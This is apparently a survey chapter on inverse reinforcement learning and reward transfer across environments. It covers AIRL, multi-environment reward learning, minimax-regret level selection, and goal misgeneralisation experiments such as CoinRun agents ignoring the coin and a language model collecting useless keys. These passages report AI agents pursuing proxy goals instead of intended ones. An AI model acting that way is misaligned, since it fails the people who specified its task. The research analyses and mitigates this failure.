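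The two papers also differ in the kind of reward the learner must infer. In the 2024 mazes, the reward depends only on the square. In the 2026 mazes, each combination of square and action has its own reward, and all but three of the 245 rewards are zero. The learner therefore has to rule out, for example, that the expert is rewarded simply for moving left. An open maze without a reachable goal is useful for checking this, because the expert has no other reason to prefer one direction.

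## Neural reward learning from fixed and randomised simulators

A simulated robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, which vary continuously, so a learner can't store a separate reward for each state or solve for every action value. Researchers instead use a neural network to compute the reward from the state, and they replace exact planning with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Reinforcement learning doesn't require known dynamics, but it takes a great many practice runs.

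### Turning the likelihood into a contest

Maximum-entropy learning assumes an entropy-regularised expert. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the reward network. If each action has only one outcome, a trajectory τ has the probability

P(τ | θ) = exp(Σ γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t)) / Z(θ),

and the learner looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Z(θ) adds up the numerator over all possible trajectories, which nobody can do when there are too many states to list. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason for using the adversarial method described below.

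The gradient of the log-likelihood is easier to estimate. It equals the average gradient of the total reward over the demonstrations, minus the same average over trajectories from a simulated expert trained on the current reward. The learner therefore raises the reward for what the real expert does and lowers it for what the simulated expert does, until the two behave alike. However, each small change to the reward requires training a new simulated expert.

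Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, trains the reward and the policy side by side instead. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from originals. In AIRL's simplest form, the discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

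D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a neural network. The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Averaged over the policy's own actions, the second term is the entropy bonus, so the policy is learning to be an entropy-regularised expert with reward f. (The background section of the paper prints this reward with the opposite sign, which would train the policy to look *unlike* the expert. *ARM-IRL* (2025) repeats the slip.)

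Suppose the expert goes left from some state 80% of the time and the discriminator has learned f = log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right, but the policy still picks each direction half the time. A step left gets a reward of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and a step right gets log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so the policy learns to go left more often. Once it also goes left 80% of the time, both rewards are zero and D is 1/2 for each direction.

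At that point f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. This is the reward from the corridor example that only restates the expert's behaviour and becomes useless when the two ends are swapped. GAIL, the imitation method that AIRL resembles, yields no reward when training succeeds, because its discriminator has no special form and outputs 1/2 for every input.

### Splitting off the shaping term

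To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues build f from two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g is the reward and depends only on the current state. The other two terms are potential shaping, with h as the potential. h can account for the part of the expert's preference for an action that comes from where the action leads, and the learner discards h after training. In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, they show that g ends up equal to that reward and h to the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

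They call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics considered. Their main theorem is that a state-only reward that fits an expert's policy in one environment is disentangled for all dynamics, provided that the true reward is also state-only and that chains of links connect all the states. As before, two states are linked if the expert can reach either from the same state. They also prove that, conversely, only state-only rewards can be disentangled for every possible dynamics.

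In random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better there than acting at random. Two harder tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved to the other side, and only state-only AIRL got there consistently. In the second, a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run lost the use of its two front legs. A policy trained with the AIRL reward turned the ant round and crawled on the hind legs, scoring 130. A GAIL policy copied from the intact ant scored −59, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 316.

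The state-only restriction can also reduce performance in the environment where the expert acted. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL matched the expert with an unrestricted reward (1,840 against 1,811) but scored only 892 with a state-only one.

### Is one environment really enough?

Cao and colleagues object that the theorem's condition is imprecise about the role of actions and, on some readings, isn't sufficient. If there is only one action, the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, even when every state is linked to every other. The same problem can arise with two actions. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and in each of them one action leads to B and the other leads to A or C with equal probability. All three states are linked, but adding 1 to A's reward and subtracting 1 from C's changes neither action's expected reward, so behaviour can't reveal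 the difference. Cao and colleagues show that the condition also works with random moves if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. The example doesn't meet this requirement because each state has two actions and three possible next states.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL with a different condition. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's choices to get a table P, and require the rank of P − I to be |S| − 1. This is a mistake, because averaging over the actions discards the comparison between them, which is the evidence about the reward. The ring of six cells from the discussion of state-only rewards passes their test, with a rank of 5, although demonstrations there can't reveal a bonus on the even cells that is offset on the odd ones. Their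 example of a failure has two states that the expert can't leave and a third state that leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. If three different actions produce those moves, the expert's choices among them reveal how it values all three states, so the reward is identifiable even though the example fails the test.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) also use this rank condition to defend AIRL in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They draw the transition probabilities at random and prove that, as the number of states grows, the rank is almost certain to be high enough. They conclude that AIRL's poor transfer in other researchers' tests comes from the training algorithm rather than the framework. Besides the problem with the condition itself, the proof relies on random transitions, while those in real environments are structured. An agent in a maze,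 for example, can move only to neighbouring squares. They extend the analysis to cases where the positions of some obstacles are known, which only partly addresses this limitation.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has better support for its point about training, which compares two common ways of training the policy. PPO learns only from fresh runs of the current policy, while SAC reuses old runs and adds an entropy bonus. In five transfer tests, including one where the ant's legs became twice as long, the best combination was to learn the reward with PPO and then train the new policy with SAC. This came close to training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. The paper attributes the poor transfer to SAC leaving a trace of the expert's policy in the reward. This explanation is less convincing than the experiments, because its derivation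 assumes that the learner has an entropy bonus and the expert does not. That mismatch disappears when the expert is entropy-regularised, as in the original theorem.

### One reward, many environments

A learner with demonstrations from several environments doesn't have to rely on a single one to identify the reward. The neural method of Kleine Buening and colleagues gives every environment i its own policy πᵢ and its own shaping network hᵢ, while all the environments share one reward network g:

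fᵢ(s, s′) = g(s) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s).

The shaping networks must differ because each stands for a value function, and the value of a state depends on the dynamics. If training succeeds, fᵢ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy in environment i. With deterministic moves, this gives the same equations that Cao and colleagues use to identify a reward from two environments, with one unknown value function for each. The training loop has four steps:

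1. Run each policy in its own environment.
2. Train each discriminator to separate that environment's demonstrations from its policy's runs, adjusting the shared g along with the separate hᵢ.
3. Improve each policy with the reward from its own discriminator.
4. Repeat, and at the end keep only g.

The shared reward must be state-only, because what an action does varies between environments.

They tested this on a continuous maze and three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, HalfCheetah, and the snake-like Swimmer. For each task they built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, by adding walls to the maze and changing gravity and body features for the robots. Every learner received 50 demonstrations. The fixed-environment learner got all of them in the unmodified base environment. The others got ten demonstrations in each of five environments, or five in each of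 ten environments for the maze, always including the base. One learner drew the other environments at random, and one chose them using a version of maximin regret.

The table gives average scores in the unseen test environments, with standard errors. A random policy scores 0 and an expert trained in the test environment scores 100. The ant results come from the paper's appendix.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
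|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, chosen environments | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 | −86 ± 5 |
| Reward learning, randomised | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 |
| Reward learning, fixed (AIRL) | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 | −97 ± 5 |
| RIME | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 | −45 ± 8 |
| GAIL | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 75 ± 4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22 ± 0 | 27 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 | 69 ± 1 |

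For behaviour cloning on Hopper, the paper's main text reports −6 and its appendix reports 27. The −6 looks like a copying error because it matches the entry for GAIL on HalfCheetah, so the table above uses the appendix.

The clearest gain from variety is on Hopper, where randomised environments raised the score from 34 to 56. The evidence for choosing environments is weaker. Random draws did about as well as chosen environments on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the advantage of choosing is less than two standard errors in every column. Choosing looks most promising in the maze, where its results were also more consistent. The 20 maze environments included one where the agent couldn't move at all and some that closely resembled the base, and the learner that chose its environments avoided these. Changes to gravity and body shape may provide more similar information, which would leave little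 to gain from selection, as happened in some of the 2026 experiments.

In the maze, more demonstrations from the base environment barely improved the score. With varied environments, the score rose until about 25 demonstrations and then levelled off at around 65. The agent has to collect three targets in any order, but the expert always took the right one first, then the middle, then the left. A map of the fixed-environment reward shows that it favoured this order. Even a state-only reward could do so, because the state includes a record of which targets the agent has already collected. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, the learned reward penalised collecting the other two. The theorem on disentangled rewards assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy in every state, but this expert never visited the states where it had collected the left target first. The reward learned from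 several environments didn't prefer any order.

### Where copying won

On Swimmer, both GAIL and behaviour cloning scored above 100, which means that policies copied from the base environment did better in the altered environments than experts trained there. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained all their experts for the same number of steps, and the copied policies evidently still worked when gravity or body shape changed. When the old behaviour still works well, inferring a reward doesn't help, and relearning the behaviour from an imperfect reward introduces new errors.

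On the ant task, every reward-learning method scored below a random policy. Fu and colleagues had succeeded with a modified ant, but Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the simulator's default settings, under which AIRL was already known to fail. Demonstrations from more environments did not help a method that couldn't learn the reward in a single environment.

To score a learned reward, the researchers used it to train a new policy in each test environment for a fixed number of steps, so a good reward that is slow to learn from gets a low score. They used PPO, though the earlier comparison suggests that SAC might have done better. The imitation methods had no training in the test environments, so the table compares policies trained there with policies that had to work immediately.

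This matters most for RIME, which also learns from several environments. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* to produce one policy for a range of dynamics from experts at a few points in that range, such as 50%, 100% and 150% of normal gravity. They found that seeing all the experts wasn't enough if the learner practised only under normal gravity, so RIME practises in every sampled environment. It also compares its choices with the experts' in each state, instead of matching the overall frequency of state-action pairs, because frequencies mixed across several environments no longer determine a unique policy.

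Chae and colleagues report large gains over ordinary imitation, but in the table RIME does well only on Hopper. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest this is because their environments differ from each other much more than those in the original study. A more basic obstacle in the maze is that the agent observes its position and the targets it has collected but not the walls, so no single policy based on these observations can take a different detour in each maze. A reward learner avoids this problem by training a new policy for each maze.

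### Levels that a discriminator can memorise

Randomisation can also give the discriminator a shortcut. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) studies games that generate a new level for every episode. For example, if the expert's levels contain either three objects and four enemies or five objects and one enemy, the discriminator can recognise a demonstration by counting objects and enemies, regardless of what the player does. The reward then favours those levels rather than the expert's behaviour.

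Their remedy is to generate a small set of levels, record one demonstration in each and train the learner's policy only on those levels. Expert and learner then see the same levels, so only their behaviour can distinguish them. They then use the learned reward to train a new agent on the full range of levels. In MiniGrid, where the agent crosses two or three rooms to reach a goal, 40 levels with 40 demonstrations gave nearly expert performance on new levels. With 30 levels, the agent did well on those levels but the reward didn't generalise. Ordinary AIRL on unrestricted random levels failed with 100 demonstrations and needed 1,000.

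In three tasks from another game, DeepCrawl, 10 or 20 levels were enough. Policies learned with GAIL from the same levels did much worse on new ones. In a maze task, for example, they scored 34 against 142. Removing the shaping term from the reward model also hurt performance, even on the levels with demonstrations.

Sestini and colleagues used one shaping network for all levels, which can work because the network takes the whole map as input and can adjust its values to the layout. Kleine Buening and colleagues' networks don't take the walls or the gravity as input, so each environment needs its own network. This design also guards against the shortcut, since each discriminator compares the expert and the policy only within one environment.

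### Rewards that adapt to one demonstration

In these studies the reward stays the same while the environment changes. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) instead kept the dynamics fixed during training and varied the goal from one demonstration to the next. Their method, PEMIRL, needs no task labels. It learns a reward f(s, a, m), where m is a short code for the task, together with a network that infers m from a single demonstration. The reward network could ignore m, so training also favours rewards that produce behaviour from which m is easy to infer.

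After training, the learner saw one demonstration with a new goal and then had to reach that goal in changed dynamics. With the wall of the maze moved to the other side, PEMIRL scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while copied policies and plain AIRL scored about −29. On the ant with disabled legs, PEMIRL scored 153 against the expert's 331, and the other methods all scored below zero. When the dynamics did not change, the best imitation methods did about as well as PEMIRL. Its advantage appeared only when the old route or gait stopped working, the same pattern that Fu and colleagues had found. PEMIRL can learn a new goal from one demonstration after training on many related goals, but the training demonstrations all come from one set of dynamics, so they lack the contrasts between environments that help identify a reward.

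Both 2025 papers above build on AIRL's discriminator. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the multi-task approach to process control, and *ARM-IRL* relies on the original argument that a state-only reward does not depend on the training dynamics. The main advance of 2026 for varied environments, the curvature criterion, does not cover neural networks that learn their own features.

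### Who has to give the demonstrations

In ordinary reinforcement learning, randomising the simulator to make a policy robust takes little human effort, because a program does all the acting and can practise in thousands of variants. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that inverse reinforcement learning lacks this advantage, because a person may have to demonstrate the task again in each new variant. If a demonstration takes one minute, the 1,000 that ordinary AIRL needed in MiniGrid would take a person nearly 17 hours, and the 40 that Sestini and colleagues needed would take 40 minutes.

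The reward-learning experiments in this area use trained programs instead of people as experts, which makes demonstrations easy to collect. However, the researchers trained those programs on a reward they had written themselves, so they did not need to infer it. The results show how well the algorithms work with consistent experts, but do not show how well they would work with a person who tires, or who needs practice every time gravity or a limb changes.

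Choosing environments saves a person's time but takes more computation. With the neural version of maximin regret, the number of training runs grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine. That would be worthwhile to save a surgeon's time. If the expert is a program, it is probably simpler to record demonstrations in all 20 environments.

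## How fixed training environments confuse goals with their surroundings

Two features are *confounded* when they always occur together in training, so the learner cannot tell which of them matters. In the continuous maze, for example, the learner trained on only one maze wrongly inferred that the order in which the expert collected the targets was part of the goal.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles to a coin at the far end of the level. Suppose the reward has one weight for each feature:

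R(s) = w₁ × coin(s) + w₂ × end(s),

where coin(s) is 1 when the player reaches the coin and end(s) is 1 when the player reaches the end of the level. As long as the coin lies at the end, both features switch from 0 to 1 at the same moment, so the player's behaviour depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. The weights (10, 0), (0, 10) and (25, −15) all fit. If someone moves the coin to the middle, a player with the first weights goes for the coin, and one with the second runs past it. A player with the third takes the coin and then keeps away from the end.

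By the curvature criterion for choosing environments, levels with the coin at the end give no information about how the total is divided between w₁ and w₂, no matter how many are used or how much their obstacles differ.

### Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

Confounding also affects a program that receives the reward directly, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer of CoinRun can give the intended reward, 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, but the program still receives every reward at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh found in inverse reinforcement learning. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting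 Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals can cause goal misgeneralisation.

The evidence is equally ambiguous for both learners, but a Bayesian reward learner can keep both explanations in its posterior, plan cautiously and ask for another demonstration. A trained policy has no list of candidate goals, so its behaviour in a new level depends on what the network and training method happen to learn most easily. The policy's goal is also harder to inspect, because researchers have to infer it from behaviour, whereas a reward learner outputs a reward function.

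However, the problem is easier to fix for the program trained by reward, because after someone moves the coin, the game gives the reward at the coin's new position without an expert having to play the new level.

A policy that copies demonstrations faces the same ambiguity and can also pick up cues from the expert's own past actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) gives the example of a driving policy that receives the car's speed as an input and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. The paper calls such confusions a "standing hazard" of imitation learning because researchers have needed a separate fix for each. It also analyses a case in which copying part of the input solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

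### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A program generates an almost unlimited supply of levels, but the coin is always on the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

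Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Moving it in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. They also calculated how often a player would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

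*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. The trained agent found coins anywhere in the level, so the coin doesn't have to appear everywhere during training.

The small amount of variety that was enough in CoinRun was not enough in a maze where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, which they enlarged from size 1 to size 16. Larger regions improved the results, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

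In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training levels don't show whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so this result shows only that the agent followed colour more often than shape.

An agent can also confuse a goal with a means to it. In Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys are more frequent than rewards.

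Training on levels with a moved coin may help even if they provide no reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that continued learning in such levels without reward information and then pursued the coin. Someone still had to supply levels where the coin was not at the end.

### Imitation from a single layout

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, tested the same problem with human demonstrations. A simulated robot with a gripper performs eight tasks on a flat surface, such as pushing a block into a corner or sorting blocks by colour. For each task, the learner sees ten demonstrations that all start from the same arrangement. The tests then change one aspect at a time. A robot scores 1 if it matches a perfect demonstrator and 0 if it does nothing.

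| Test | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Objects and robot shifted slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Completely new layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Some tasks lack some of the tests, so small differences between rows mean little, but performance clearly collapsed in new layouts. In one task, the robot drove in a similar arc wherever it started. Changes to friction and motor strength reduced performance much less. In the six tasks other than sorting, GAIL averaged 0.87 in the original arrangement and 0.85 with changed dynamics. These changes were deliberately subtle, so we can infer little from them about a robot that loses the use of two legs.

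The camera partly determines which features the learner confuses. When the task was to drive into a coloured region and the camera moved with the robot, GAIL scored 0.71 in new layouts and 0.40 with new colours. With a fixed camera, it scored 0.08 in new layouts and 0.95 with new colours. Toyer and colleagues observed that robots with the moving camera turned until the region was straight ahead and then drove forward, which works wherever the region is. The fixed camera apparently made position easier to use as a cue and colour less important.

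The usual remedies helped only a little. Slightly shifting and rotating the training images helped the cloned policies handle small displacements, but slightly changing the colours did little to help with new colours. Training one network on all eight tasks often had no effect or worsened performance. Toyer and colleagues suspect that the network used colour to identify the task, much as a discriminator can identify the expert's levels instead of the expert's behaviour.

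Toyer and colleagues chose arrangements from which a person could work out the goal, so these failures don't mean that the demonstrations were hopelessly ambiguous. A learner with a person's assumptions about objects should do much better. Their results also concern imitation more than reward inference, because the one inverse reinforcement learning method they tried worked adequately in only one task.

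### Lava on unfamiliar boards

Varied environments can also mislead a learner if there are too few of them, because features may coincide by chance. Suppose the correct first move on each board is either left or right, and the boards have 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether the lava is in the upper half. Each feature is independent of the others and as likely to be present as absent. With ten training boards, there is an 86% chance that at least one irrelevant feature predicts the correct move every time. With twenty, the chance is 0.2%. But a neural network can combine pixels into far more than 1,000 features, so some can still predict the correct move by chance across many more than twenty boards.

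Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, measured how safely agents behave after training on a limited number of boards. Each 5-by-5 board had one goal worth 1 and one lava square worth −1, and entering either one ended the episode. The agents learned by trial and error, so they had all experienced lava. A standard agent trained on 1,000 boards still walked into lava on some new ones, even when it had performed perfectly in training.

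Two additions made the agents considerably safer. The first was to average the action-value estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that one network's mistake mattered less. The second was a "blocker", a classifier that learns which moves lead straight into lava and blocks them. The blocker was probably too cautious, because with more than 100 training boards it also stopped the agent from solving some boards it would otherwise have solved.

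Kenton and colleagues then tried a simplified CoinRun with lava as the only obstacle and between 10 and 200 training levels. Combining five networks no longer reduced deaths significantly. The researchers suspect this is because the fatal decision comes earlier. On the board, an agent dies one step after the wrong move, but in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to turn back in mid-air. With only ten training levels, disagreement among the networks did help predict a death one step ahead, so an agent could use it to call for help. It was less useful for predictions ten steps ahead.

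A single layout can sometimes be enough to learn about hazards. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) trained a safety module with 24 hazards in a fixed grid, then used it to override dangerous actions while a new policy learned other tasks. This led to far fewer safety violations than a baseline without the module. The module received short-range readings of the distance to hazards, which probably made it easier to learn to avoid hazards in general than to avoid particular places.

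### Choosing levels by minimax regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a few unusual levels are not always enough, despite the 2% result from CoinRun. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner is not distinguishing, but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are.

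Domain randomisation, the standard way to train on varied levels, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average reward. If only 1% of levels are distinguishing and the best possible score in each is 1, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible average reward. If it stops within 0.02 of that reward, the agent that ignores the cheese counts as a success, although it may fail in almost every level after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the proportion of distinguishing levels is smaller than the training error, but they don't prove how often it will.

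Minimax regret replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its failures are then no longer averaged out by thousands of easy levels. If the agent can see the whole level and its training comes within 0.02 of the minimax optimum, its average regret is at most 0.02 over any mixture of the available levels.

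Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three gridworlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With domain randomisation, agents in two of the worlds (cheese in a corner, and keys and chests) pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

They compared this with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ stores and replays the levels with the highest estimated regret, while ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels. In the corner maze, every version of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

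Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in each level, which the researchers computed with a separate program. A practical alternative is to use the best score the agent has achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, the agent seldom achieved a high score in a distinguishing level by luck, so this estimate of the best possible score was too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain randomisation.

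The adversary also needs distinguishing levels. If the training distribution contains none, PLR⊥ has none to replay, and ACCEL can succeed only if its edits can create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Another limitation appears when no policy can do well on every level, perhaps because the agent can't see where the goal is. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the adversary may then keep picking levels where the agent can't improve further, so learning stagnates even though the agent could still improve on other levels. They propose a refined objective that lets learning continue.

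Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for choosing demonstrations also looks for environments with high regret, but their learner has to estimate regret from its posterior because the reward is unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training program gives the correct reward in every rare level. This is a strong assumption because a designer is most likely to have overlooked something in those levels.

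### Varying the right thing

Randomisation separates only the features that it varies independently. CoinRun's designers randomised the obstacles in every level, but this did not separate the coin from the right-hand end. More variety can also make confounding worse. Xing, Luo and colleagues found this with robots that follow written instructions (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025). In a simulation, they increased the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The robot could then identify the task from the camera angle without using the instruction, and its success rate with new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

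They measure confounding by how much one feature reveals about another. If two sets of demonstrations share no viewpoints and no instructions, and the features are independent within each set, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and instruction is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy of the viewpoints and instructions within the two sets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one instruction per set, C is 0 and the measure is 1, its maximum. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions per set, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which set a demonstration came from. To remove that clue, the sets have to overlap.

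Overlap worked well in a test with a real robot arm. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained policy on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they swapped the positions, the robot often performed the wrong task, and its success rate was 0.2. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 0.75, even though the new data never showed either original task from the other camera position. The policy apparently learned from the new demonstrations that the camera position doesn't determine the task, and this carried over to the original tasks. Using software to generate images from the missing viewpoints instead raised the success rate from 0.2 to 0.55.

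Removing misleading demonstrations can also help. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf sideways, or upwards if another book lay on top of it. The sideways demonstrations tended to have a white background, so the robot often pulled sideways when it saw white, and the upper book fell. The researchers identified the demonstrations responsible for failures and rebalanced the data, which raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

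A network can come to rely on an imperfect cue if that cue is easy to learn. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) points out that a network may use a background texture even though the object's shape predicts the right action better. This may be why the mouse kept heading for the corner after the cheese began appearing elsewhere. Another approach is to learn which inputs affect the right action and ignore the rest. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that this outperformed domain randomisation, although there are too many possible combinations of image features to check them all.

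### Finding out which goal an agent has learned

Researchers can also use varied environments after training, to find out what an agent is after. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the trained agent in the role of the expert. They list the goals that would explain its behaviour in training, then build an environment in which those goals lead to different behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, three candidates lead to these predictions:

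| Goal | Coin at the end | Coin in the middle | Coin in the middle, agent can pass through the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs through the wall |

When Langosco and colleagues ran the test with the passable wall, the agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. This fits the goal "keep moving right" and rules out the wall as the agent's destination.

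Their training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. In 950 images from the game, its estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. In the passable-wall test, the estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent kept running. The two networks had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer.

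An agent that misses the coin may also be incompetent. To separate incompetence from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of model explain a path. In one, the agent heads for some square, and in the other it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. On a 20-by-20 grid, they generated paths to a goal's old position and paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The method put the probability that the agent was goal-directed at 99.99% for the paths to the old position and 7% for the wandering paths. It can also infer which goal the agent is pursuing, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

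*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model received each gridworld as text, with instructions to reach a goal square, and chose one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it therefore doesn't seem to have relied on a fixed direction.

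When a key was added, the model sometimes picked it up without needing it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one of them with a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the paths would do so in about half.

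Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games in its training data to associate keys with progress. The same confusion occurred in Keys and Chests, but here nobody trained the model on the task, and the prompt stated the goal.

Wrong moves are hard to interpret because the model may misperceive the grid. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may come from a wrong map instead of a wrong goal. But only about 70% of the reconstructed squares were correct, and changing the internal activity in single layers didn't change the model's moves. The model may therefore not use the reconstructed map to choose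 its moves.

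## What happens when assumptions about the expert or the environment fail

A learner that combines demonstrations from several environments usually assumes that the expert has the same reward function in all of them, understands each one and replans for each. It also treats as known how random the expert's choices are, how heavily the expert discounts the future and how each environment works. If any of these assumptions is false, the learner may find a reward that fits the demonstrations but is wrong. Demonstrations from another environment can expose the mistake if no single reward explains all the demonstrations together. They can also make the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

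### A reward that changed overnight

In the corridor example, the reward is 1 at the left end and x at the right. On Monday x is 0.2, and the expert starts in cell 3 and goes left, so the learner infers that x is below 1.11. By Tuesday the expert's tastes have changed and x is 5. The expert starts in cell 4 and goes right, so the learner infers that x is above 0.9. The learner concludes that x is between 0.9 and 1.11, a range that includes neither day's value.

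A third demonstration can expose the error. If the expert starts in cell 3 on Wednesday and x is still 5, it goes right, and no value of x fits all three days. This contradiction arises only if the learner assumes an optimal expert. A Bayesian learner with a Boltzmann-rational expert model treats one of the choices as a slip and settles on a compromise value of x. To detect the error, it has to check separately whether the expert slips more often than the model predicts.

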